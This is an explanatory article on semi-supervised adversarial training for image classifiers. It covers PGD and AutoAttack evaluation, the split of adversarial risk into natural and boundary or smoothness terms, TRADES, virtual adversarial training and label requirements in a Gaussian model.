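# Semi-supervised adversarial training: unlabelled data, risk decomposition and pseudo-labels

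## Adversarial training and its need for data

Semi-supervised adversarial training is a family of methods for making a classifier withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs when only some of the training data is labelled. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An image classifier is usually a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers fit to pictures labelled by people. These networks classify new pictures very accurately, but a change too faint for a person to see can switch the label they return. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers train the network on adversarial examples, and it requires far more data than ordinary training.

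### Small perturbations and two kinds of risk

A digital picture is a list $x$ of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. To fix which changes count as small, researchers choose a radius $\epsilon$ and allow the attacker any picture $x'$ in the set

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

The quantity $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single number, so the attacker may alter every number at once, each by at most $\epsilon$. The set is called the $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") ball around $x$. For CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in most of the experiments, the usual radius is 8/255. Image files store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

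The radius has to be small enough for the right answer to stay the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) give the extreme case in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. An attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half the range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label reliably.

Now let $f$ be a classifier, and let $(x, y)$ be a random picture with its true label. The natural risk of $f$ is the probability that it mislabels the unaltered picture:

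$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y\right].$$

The adversarial risk is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \Pr\left[\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq y\right].$$

Natural accuracy is one minus natural risk, and robust accuracy is one minus adversarial risk. Adversarial risk is always at least as large as natural risk because $x$ lies in its own ball, so any picture that $f$ misclassifies without an attacker counts towards both.

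### Training against the worst perturbation

A count of errors jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no hint of how to improve the weights. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Ordinary training makes the average loss on unaltered pictures small. For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues put a maximum inside the average:

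$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right].$$

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most at the current weights. The outer minimization then looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation.

No formula solves the inner problem for a neural network, so one searches. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the ball and repeats the step

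$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left( x^t + \alpha \, \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each brightness value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the ball. (Projected gradient descent increases the loss here because it is descent on the negative loss.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 inside a ball of radius 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. They then updated the weights on the perturbed pictures with the original labels before moving to the next batch. With seven gradient computations before each update, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

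The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation than PGD because it takes a single step of size $\epsilon$, but it is a poor substitute in training when $\epsilon$ is large. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

Whether PGD comes close to the true maximum loss has to be tested empirically. Mądry's group ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies on gradients alone.

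### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Robust accuracy depends on how a network classifies every point in the ball around each test image, and nobody can check every point. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, researchers attack the network and count the test images on which the attack fails. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of those images. Other methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

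A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. With the same weights, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues is 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

For other networks the error is much larger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced it to two features of ordinary PGD, the fixed step size $\alpha$ and the cross-entropy loss. A poorly chosen step size can stall the search. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of its decisions. One published defence kept 89.48% robust accuracy under an improved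 PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% when the same search used a different loss.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it still works when gradients are flat. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. A network from Mądry's group, with 87.14% natural accuracy, had 44.04% robust accuracy under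 AutoAttack, so the older PGD figure had been only slightly off.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened in 2020, made AutoAttack the common test. Croce and colleagues fixed the perturbation radii (8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for the larger ImageNet images) and evaluated submitted models themselves instead of copying reported results. They also excluded designs that mainly hinder gradient-based attacks, such as classifiers with random components. The leaderboard flags models for which AutoAttack appears unreliable, and if anyone finds a stronger attack, it lists the lower accuracy beside the original. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the CIFAR-10 evaluation covers all 10,000 test images. Even so, the standard error is about half a percentage point at robust accuracies near 50%, so a difference of a few tenths between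 two methods may be due to chance.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's perturbations at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out almost all of the altered images. This is a fair point about real attackers, who may have to get past a detector. It matters less for comparing training methods, where the main thing is that every model is given the same test.

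In one column of the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues mark every model trained on extra images, because these images give a clear advantage in both natural and robust accuracy.

### The gap between training and test images

The old network of Mądry and colleagues shows the reason most clearly. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it has a natural accuracy of about 87% and a robust accuracy of about 46%. Of every 100 new pictures, it gets about 13 wrong without an attacker, and an attacker can cause it to misclassify about 41 more. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that its robust accuracy on the training pictures is close to 100%. Robust accuracy on the test set has risen since, and the best leaderboard entry in 2021 reached 66.56% with extra data.

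The near-perfect training score rules out two explanations, that the network was too small for the task and that the optimiser failed to find good weights. Either problem would have lowered the score on the training images too. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, small networks trained against PGD did sometimes fail in this way, returning the same label for every picture. The large network learned to resist attack on its 50,000 training photographs but lacked most of that resistance on new photographs of the same kind, a shortfall called the robust generalisation gap.

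Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argued that a training set large enough for high natural accuracy can be far too small for high robust accuracy. They proved this for a simple artificial distribution and found the same pattern when they trained networks on subsets of real image datasets.

The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) calls the difference between the two numbers of examples the *sample complexity gap*, and its size depends on the images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. They attributed this to the pixels, nearly all of which are black or white, so rounding each one removes a small perturbation. Rounding does not work this way on photographs. When the same group trained a network adversarially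 on CIFAR-10, it reached 47% robust accuracy on the test set, about 50 points below its training score.

### Unlabelled images as a source of data

Uesato and colleagues observe that anyone can scrape more photographs off the web, but labelling them requires hiring people to look at each one. Semi-supervised learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one.

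Self-training is one of the oldest techniques in semi-supervised learning. As Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, a model is trained on the labelled examples, labels the rest, and is trained again on everything. A label that comes from a model instead of a person is called a pseudo-label. It can be hard, naming one class, or soft, giving a probability to each class. A model that learns from its own guesses can overfit to them, and soft labels help guard against this because they preserve some of the model's uncertainty.

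Another technique, which closely resembles adversarial training, does not need guessed classes. It penalises the network whenever a small perturbation of an unlabelled image changes the network's prediction. Detecting such a change does not require knowing the correct class.

Najafi and colleagues stress, however, that unlabelled pictures are useless for classification without some assumption about how pictures relate to their labels, and that a bad assumption can make accuracy worse. But robustness may be a favourable case. Most earlier work in semi-supervised learning aimed at natural accuracy, where the model that supplies the pseudo-labels is the one that needs improving. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) noted that when the goal is robustness, the labelled data already suffice to train an accurate classifier, though not a robust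 one, so its pseudo-labels on unaltered pictures should mostly be right.

Three image collections recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, with 50,000 labelled training images.
- 80 Million Tiny Images is the huge, uncurated collection from web searches out of which people selected and labelled CIFAR-10. It can supply unlabelled pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, along with a great many that do not.
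- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of photographed digits. It has about 73,000 training images and another 531,000 extra ones, all labelled.

SVHN is large enough that Schmidt and colleagues saw natural accuracy level off while robust accuracy was still rising with more images. Its size also lets an experimenter test how much labels help by training once with the labels of the extra images removed and again with the true labels restored, so that any difference is due to the labels alone. Using pictures from Tiny Images is more realistic, but they lack a complete set of true labels for comparison, and some belong to none of the ten classes.

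In the min-max objective above, both the attacker's search and the engineer's loss use the true label $y$, so adversarial training in that form needs a label for every picture. In 2019, four groups independently asked whether the extra data must be labelled. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Uesato and colleagues hid most of the labels in CIFAR-10 and SVHN to see how much robustness would remain, and then also used Tiny Images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, derived a method from a bound on adversarial risk and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, again by removing labels. Najafi and colleagues worked from distributionally robust learning, in which the adversary can shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount, instead of changing each picture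 within a fixed radius.

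## Splitting adversarial risk into a classification term and a smoothness term

Part of adversarial risk depends only on whether the classifier's prediction changes when an attacker perturbs the image, so it can be computed without the true label. The theoretical case for unlabelled data starts by separating this part from the rest.

### The exact identity

If $f$ already mislabels $x$, the attacker wins by leaving the picture alone. If $f$ labels $x$ correctly, the attacker has to find a perturbation that changes the label. The two cases never overlap, and together they cover every picture that counts towards adversarial risk, so their probabilities add up:

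$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f),$$

$$R_{\text{bdy}}(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) = y \text{ and } \exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq y\right].$$

The second term is called the boundary risk. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the name and derived the identity for two classes. A correctly classified picture contributes to this risk when it lies within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other.

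The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural risk of 13%. An attacker adds 41 percentage points to this, and that increase is the boundary risk, which makes up three quarters of the total. Uesato and colleagues concluded from these figures that improving robustness on new images depends mainly on reducing boundary risk.

Measuring boundary risk still requires labels, because its definition includes the condition $f(x) = y$. Suppose an attacker changes the prediction on an unlabelled picture from "cat" to "dog". The picture counts towards boundary risk if it shows a cat, but towards natural risk if it shows a truck, because then the classifier was wrong before the attack.

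### The smoothness bound

To remove the label, drop the requirement that the first answer be correct. Call a picture unstable if some allowed perturbation changes the prediction, whatever the true label. The smoothness term is the probability of drawing an unstable picture:

$$R_{\text{smooth}}(f) = \Pr\left[\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq f(x)\right].$$

Every picture that counts towards boundary risk is unstable, since $f(x) = y$ and $f(x') \neq y$ together give $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Boundary risk is therefore at most the smoothness term, which gives the bound that Uesato and colleagues use:

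$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) \le R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{smooth}}(f).$$

Natural risk is the classification term of this bound, and only that term requires true labels. The price is that the identity has become an inequality. Take 1,000 test pictures that fall into four groups:

| | Stable | Unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at $x$ | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Wrong at $x$ | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

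Natural risk is 10% and boundary risk is 30%, so adversarial risk is 40% by the identity. The smoothness term is 36%, so the bound is 46%. The bound is 6 points higher than the adversarial risk because it double-counts the 60 pictures that are both misclassified and unstable.

The table also shows that adversarial risk is the probability that a picture is wrong, unstable or both. The double counting can therefore never exceed the natural risk, so the bound is close for an accurate classifier. Adversarial risk is also never below the smoothness term, so unlabelled pictures alone give a lower limit on adversarial risk. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the smoothness term must lie between 41% and 54%, and the bound between 54% and 67%.

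The literature sometimes confuses boundary risk with the smoothness term. *THAT* (2021), which proposes a training method for tasks with many classes, states the exact identity but defines boundary risk without requiring $f(x)$ to be correct. The identity does not hold under that definition, and in the example above the formula would give 46% instead of 40%.

Zhai and colleagues reached the same split independently, under the names "stability" and "accuracy". Their theorem goes one step further and replaces natural risk, which nobody can observe exactly, with the error $\hat{R}$ on $n$ labelled training examples plus two corrections. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of those examples,

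$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) \le R_{\text{smooth}}(f) + \hat{R}(f) + \text{Rad}_n(\mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\text{Rad}_n(\mathcal{F})$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best classifier in the family $\mathcal{F}$ can match random labels on the $n$ examples. The last three terms form a standard bound from ordinary supervised learning, so the labelled data are needed only to control ordinary classification error, as they would be without an attacker. The theorem is less useful for calculating numerical error bounds. If the family contains a classifier for every possible labelling of the examples, the Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%. Large neural networks come close to this because they can memorise random labels.

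### A bound with a teacher's labels

The smoothness term compares the prediction at $x'$ with the classifier's own prediction at $x$. One can compare it instead with the label $t(x)$ that a separate model, the teacher, gives to the unaltered picture. The classifier $f$ is then the student, and its adversarial risk satisfies

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) \le \Pr\left[t(x) \neq y\right] + \Pr\left[\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : f(x') \neq t(x)\right].$$

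The first term is the teacher's natural risk, and the second is the student's adversarial error measured against the teacher's labels. The proof takes two lines. For every $x'$,

$$\mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq y] \le \mathbf{1}[t(x) \neq y] + \mathbf{1}[f(x') \neq t(x)],$$

because if both terms on the right are zero, then $f(x') = t(x) = y$. Taking the maximum over $x'$ in the ball and then the average over pictures gives the bound. Zhai and colleagues prove their own split with the same inequality, using $f(x)$ where $t(x)$ stands here, so the smoothness bound is the special case in which the classifier is its own teacher.

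Suppose the teacher mislabels 5% of pictures and an attacker can make the student's prediction differ from the teacher's label on 38%. The student's adversarial risk is then at most 43%, and exchanging $y$ and $t(x)$ in the inequality shows that it is at least 33%. Measuring the student's adversarial risk against the teacher's labels instead of the true labels therefore changes it by at most the teacher's error rate.

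Once the teacher is fixed, the first term of the bound is constant, so training the student can change only the second term. This term can be computed for an image without its true label. Uesato and colleagues' fixed-target method, UAT-FT, trains the student on a smooth version of it.

### From counting errors to a trainable loss

All of these risks count errors, so training needs a smooth substitute. Zhang and colleagues proposed one called TRADES, which adds a penalty for unstable predictions to the ordinary loss. Let $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ be the list of probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the classes. In the form that Carmon and colleagues use, the objective is

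$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\right].$$

The first part of the objective is the cross-entropy on the unaltered picture, which replaces natural risk. The second part replaces the smoothness term and uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they become more different. Suppose a network with two classes gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at $x$. If an attacker shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. If the shift is to 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.55. The objective penalises both shifts, although only the second changes the predicted label.

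(In their paper, Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$. Carmon and colleagues point out that the paper also has the two lists of probabilities the other way round, while the published code follows the order above.)

PGD carries out the inner search. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when $x' = x$, so the gradient there is also zero and a search started from $x$ would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore start it from $x$ plus a little random noise. Uesato and colleagues had more success when the attacker instead tried to push the prediction away from the network's current top label, though they still used a KL divergence as the loss for updating the weights.

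#### What the TRADES theorem covers

The theorem behind TRADES is about two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$. The classifier is the sign of a score $s(x)$, so the product $s(x)y$ is positive when the answer is correct, and $s(x)s(x')$ is positive when the answers at $x$ and $x'$ agree. A surrogate loss $\phi$ turns each product into a smooth penalty. Zhang and colleagues require $\phi$ to be classification-calibrated, a mild condition: wherever one label is likelier than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. They then prove that, for every distribution and every $\lambda > 0$,

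$$R_{\text{adv}} - R_{\text{nat}}^* \le \psi^{-1}\left(R_\phi - R_\phi^*\right) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \phi\left(\frac{s(x)\,s(x')}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $R_\phi$ is the expected surrogate loss on unaltered pictures, the asterisks mark the lowest values any classifier can reach, and $\psi$ is an increasing function that depends on $\phi$. For the hinge loss $\phi(a) = \max\{1 - a, 0\}$, this function is $\psi(u) = u$. The last term contains no label. Zhang and colleagues obtain it by dropping the correctness condition from boundary risk, as in the smoothness bound, and then replacing the count of unstable pictures with $\phi$.

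In a second theorem, Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions and classifiers. For any gap between adversarial risk and the lowest natural risk, they construct a case in which the bound is almost exact. The case has only two pictures and a classifier that gives both the less likely label. This classifier has no boundary risk, so the theorem doesn't show that the bound is close for an accurate network with many unstable pictures.

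Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sides of the bound on real images, using a network trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3. The right side exceeded the left by only 0.59 to 0.68 percentage points, which they took as evidence that the bound is tight. But the network's adversarial risk was only 0.57% to 0.66%, so the bound was about twice the true value.

Neither theorem covers the objective that engineers minimise on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues leave out $\psi^{-1}$ to simplify the implementation, and they describe the extension to more than two classes as a heuristic. *THAT* criticises the KL divergence for tasks with many classes, because most of the penalty then comes from near-zero-probability labels that nobody would consider in practice.

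#### The role of β

The number $\beta$ sets how much a unit of instability costs relative to a unit of cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with different values and attacked each version with twenty steps of PGD at a radius of 0.031, close to the usual 8/255. Applying the exact identity to their accuracies gives:

| $\beta$ | Natural risk | Boundary risk | Adversarial risk |
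|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

A larger $\beta$ reduces boundary risk but raises natural risk, and the reduction per point of added natural risk shrinks as $\beta$ grows. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowers boundary risk by about 22 points and adds 4 points of natural risk, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers boundary risk by 11 points and adds 5 points of natural risk. On MNIST, natural accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2% between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that natural accuracy fell less on MNIST because the digits are easier to classify.

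### Virtual adversarial training

The label-free penalty is older than TRADES and comes from research on natural accuracy. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) wanted to stop networks from overfitting to small labelled sets. They measured a network's sensitivity at $x$ by the largest KL divergence between its predictions at $x$ and at $x + r$, where $r$ is a perturbation of limited Euclidean length, and added it to the training loss as a penalty.

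*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses the word "virtual" because an unlabelled picture has no true label for the attacker to work against. The method substitutes the network's current prediction, which should be close to the truth if the labelled set is large enough. It averages the penalty over labelled and unlabelled pictures and computes the ordinary loss on the labelled ones alone.

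Their search for $r$ takes much less computation than PGD. The divergence has zero gradient at $r = 0$, so its size for small $r$ depends on the second derivatives, and the most damaging direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives. Multiplying a random vector by that matrix several times approximates this eigenvector, and a single multiplication was enough in their experiments. Training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

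This shortcut works for natural accuracy but does not make the network robust. Zhai and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels and treated the remaining training pictures as unlabelled. With one step of PGD in the inner search, which they regard as almost equivalent to virtual adversarial training, the network reached 67.1% natural accuracy and 0.12% robust accuracy. With seven steps it reached 60.5% and 33.5%. They also changed the number of steps for the labelled pictures, so the difference is not due to the unlabelled penalty alone. Nearly every picture that the one-step network classified correctly was unstable under the stronger attack, as with the FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues accordingly kept the KL penalty of virtual adversarial training for their online-target method, UAT-OT, but used ten steps of PGD to find the perturbation.

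### Does a label-free term make extra labels unnecessary?

Carmon and colleagues argue that learning to keep predictions stable "should not inherently require labels". Uesato and colleagues observe that the smoothness term does not depend on labels and conclude that one can minimise it on unlabelled data alone. The bound alone doesn't imply that robustness can be achieved with as few labels as ordinary accuracy.

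A classifier that answers "cat" for every picture has a smoothness term of zero. On ten equally common classes it is wrong 90% of the time, so its adversarial risk is 90%. Minimising the smoothness term alone can therefore produce a useless classifier, and only the classification term prevents this. Miyato and colleagues noticed in 2015 that their untrained networks were almost perfectly smooth, because they gave nearly the same probabilities for every input, and that smoothness decreased as the networks learned. They cautioned that high smoothness does not imply a good decision boundary.

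Uesato and colleagues ran into this failure in some early runs, where training could change the network's predictions at both $x$ and $x'$ to bring them together. The easiest way to do so was to give every class the same probability on the unlabelled pictures. The network still did well on its labelled training pictures, but its accuracy on test pictures was close to chance, even without an attacker. Holding the prediction at $x$ constant during each update prevented the collapse, and so did fixed pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues caution that they examined these runs less carefully than their main experiments.

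The two terms of the bound share one set of weights, so reducing one can increase the other. A few thousand labels may be enough to train an ordinary classifier with low natural risk, but the smooth classifier may have higher natural risk. The CIFAR-10 results for different values of $\beta$ show this happening even with all 50,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme, artificial example in which they divide a line into intervals of length $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate between two classes. The classifier that labels every interval correctly has no natural risk but an adversarial risk of 100%, because every point is within $\epsilon$ of the other class. A constant classifier attains the lowest possible adversarial risk, 50%, and no amount of labelled or unlabelled data could reduce it further.

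The teacher's bound gives a better argument for unlabelled data, because the teacher's error stays fixed while the student trains. The bound is also large for a constant student, which disagrees with nine tenths of the teacher's labels if the teacher uses ten classes equally often. It is still uncertain whether training can find a student that agrees with the teacher throughout the ball around each picture. The experiments also mostly favour fixed targets. With many unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, Uesato and colleagues got clearly higher robust accuracy from fixed targets than from online targets, while on SVHN the two did about equally well. Carmon and colleagues found that an adapted form of virtual adversarial training improved little on fully supervised robust training, and that training on fixed pseudo-labels gave 3 to 6 points more accuracy.

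Reducing the smoothness term can also leave adversarial risk unchanged. In the example with 1,000 pictures, suppose training makes the 60 wrong and unstable pictures stable without correcting them. The smoothness term drops from 36% to 30% and the bound from 46% to 40%, but adversarial risk stays at 40%, since the classifier still gets those pictures wrong. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a known weakness of TRADES, which pulls the predictions at $x$ and $x'$ together whether or not the first is correct. A later method, MART, treats correctly classified and misclassified pictures separately, which requires labels.

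Finally, being able to measure the smoothness term without labels does not guarantee that training on unlabelled pictures will make it small for new ones. For one fixed classifier, 10,000 fresh unlabelled pictures are enough to estimate the share that a given attack can flip, with a standard error of half a percentage point or less. Training, however, fits the weights to the pictures it uses, so a network can become stable on those while remaining unstable on others. The network of Mądry and colleagues did this with labelled pictures. The theorem of Zhai and colleagues does not rule it out for unlabelled ones, because its smoothness term is an average over the whole distribution of pictures, and the theorem gives no number of unlabelled pictures that would make this average small.

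## Labels and inputs needed in a Gaussian model

Calculating how many labels and unlabelled images are enough requires assuming a particular data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues proved their sample complexity gap for a Gaussian model simple enough that short formulas give both risks. A year later, three of the 2019 groups showed that almost all of the extra examples can be unlabelled in the same model.

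### Two round clouds of points

The model has two equally common classes, $y = -1$ and $y = +1$. An input is a list of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\mu$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that the learner doesn't know, and $z$ is noise, drawn separately for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The inputs form two round clouds with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Learning to classify them amounts to finding the direction of $\mu$.

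Carmon and colleagues fix the scale by setting

$$\|\mu\|^2 = d, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sqrt{n_0 d}, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A typical coordinate of $\mu$ then has size 1, so an attacker who can shift each coordinate by less than ½ cannot move the centre of one cloud to the other. $n_0$ sets the noise level and is roughly the number of labels a learner needs for reasonable natural accuracy (see the formulas below).

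As a running example, let every coordinate of $\mu$ be 1, and let $d = 100{,}000$, $n_0 = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. The noise then has variance 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32. A single coordinate, with a signal of 1, is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but a classifier that adds up all 100,000 coordinates can do it very reliably.

### Both risks of a linear classifier

A linear classifier gives each coordinate a weight and returns the sign of the weighted sum, $f_\theta(x) = \text{sign}(\theta^\top x)$. It is correct when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. This quantity has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|\theta\|$, so the natural risk is

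$$R_{\text{nat}}(f_\theta) = Q(S), \qquad S = \frac{\mu^\top\theta}{\sigma\|\theta\|},$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. The ratio $S$ measures how well $\theta$ lines up with $\mu$, relative to the noise.

The best attack is just as easy to find. To reduce $y\,\theta^\top x$ as much as possible, the attacker shifts every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The total reduction is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, written $\|\theta\|_1$. Therefore

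$$R_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta) = Q\left(S - \frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_1}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right) \le Q\left(S - \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}\right).$$

The inequality holds because $\|\theta\|_1$ is at most $\sqrt{d}\,\|\theta\|$, with equality when all the weights have the same absolute value. The formula gives the exact maximum, so PGD is not needed.

A learner who knew $\mu$ would use $\theta = \mu$. In the example, this gives $S = 10$, and the attack subtracts 2.5 from it. The natural risk is then $Q(10)$ and the adversarial risk is $Q(7.5)$, both below $10^{-13}$. An almost perfectly robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is finding it from data.

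### What ten labels achieve

Multiplying a labelled input by its label gives $y_i x_i = \mu + y_i z_i$, a noisy copy of $\mu$. The obvious rule, which both Schmidt's and Carmon's groups analyse, is to average these copies:

$$\hat\theta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i.$$

The average is $\mu$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ in each coordinate. When $d$ is large, $\mu^\top\hat\theta_n$ is close to $d$ and $\|\hat\theta_n\|^2$ is close to $d + d\sigma^2/n$. Substituting the value of $\sigma^2$ gives

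$$S \approx \left(\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{d}} + \frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

With $n = n_0$ labels and a large $d$, $S$ is close to 1 and the natural risk is close to $Q(1)$, or 16%.

In the example, averaging ten labelled inputs produces weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. $S$ is 0.995 and the natural risk is 16%. The sum of the absolute weights is about 0.8 times its largest possible value, so the attack subtracts about 2.0 from $S$. The adversarial risk is therefore $Q(-1.0)$, or 84%. A classifier that always outputs $+1$ would have a lower adversarial risk, 50%.

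The averaged weights are mostly noise. On an unaltered input, the noisy weights push the sum up about as often as down, so their contributions largely cancel. The attacker benefits from every weight, because it chooses the shift in each coordinate to match the sign of that coordinate's weight, which makes the effects of the shifts add up.

The classifier needs more labels to be robust than to be accurate on natural inputs. With 100 labels, the natural risk is 0.1%, but the adversarial risk is still 15%. The averaging rule needs about 350 labels to reduce the adversarial risk to 0.1%.

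Carmon and colleagues state the general version as a proposition. There is a constant $r$ such that, whenever $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0} \ge r$, the expected natural risk of the averaging rule is at most ⅓ with $n_0$ labels, and its expected adversarial risk is at most 0.1% with

$$n \ge n_0 \cdot 4\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

labels. For a fixed $n_0$ and $\epsilon$, this number grows as the square root of $d$, while the number for fair natural accuracy doesn't grow at all.

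### A lower bound for every learner

The averaging rule might simply be a poor way to use labels. Schmidt and colleagues showed that this isn't the main reason for the gap, by proving a lower bound that covers every learning algorithm, linear or not, whatever its computing time. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, if

$$n \le n_0 \cdot \frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d},$$

then the expected adversarial risk is at least $\tfrac12(1 - 1/d)$. A learner with so few labels does practically no better than a constant answer. Apart from constants and the logarithm, this matches the number of labels that the averaging rule needs.

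The expectation includes an average over $\mu$, which Schmidt and colleagues draw from $N(0, I)$. An average of this kind is needed because, for any single $\mu$, there is a learner that ignores the data and always returns the weights that are right for that $\mu$.

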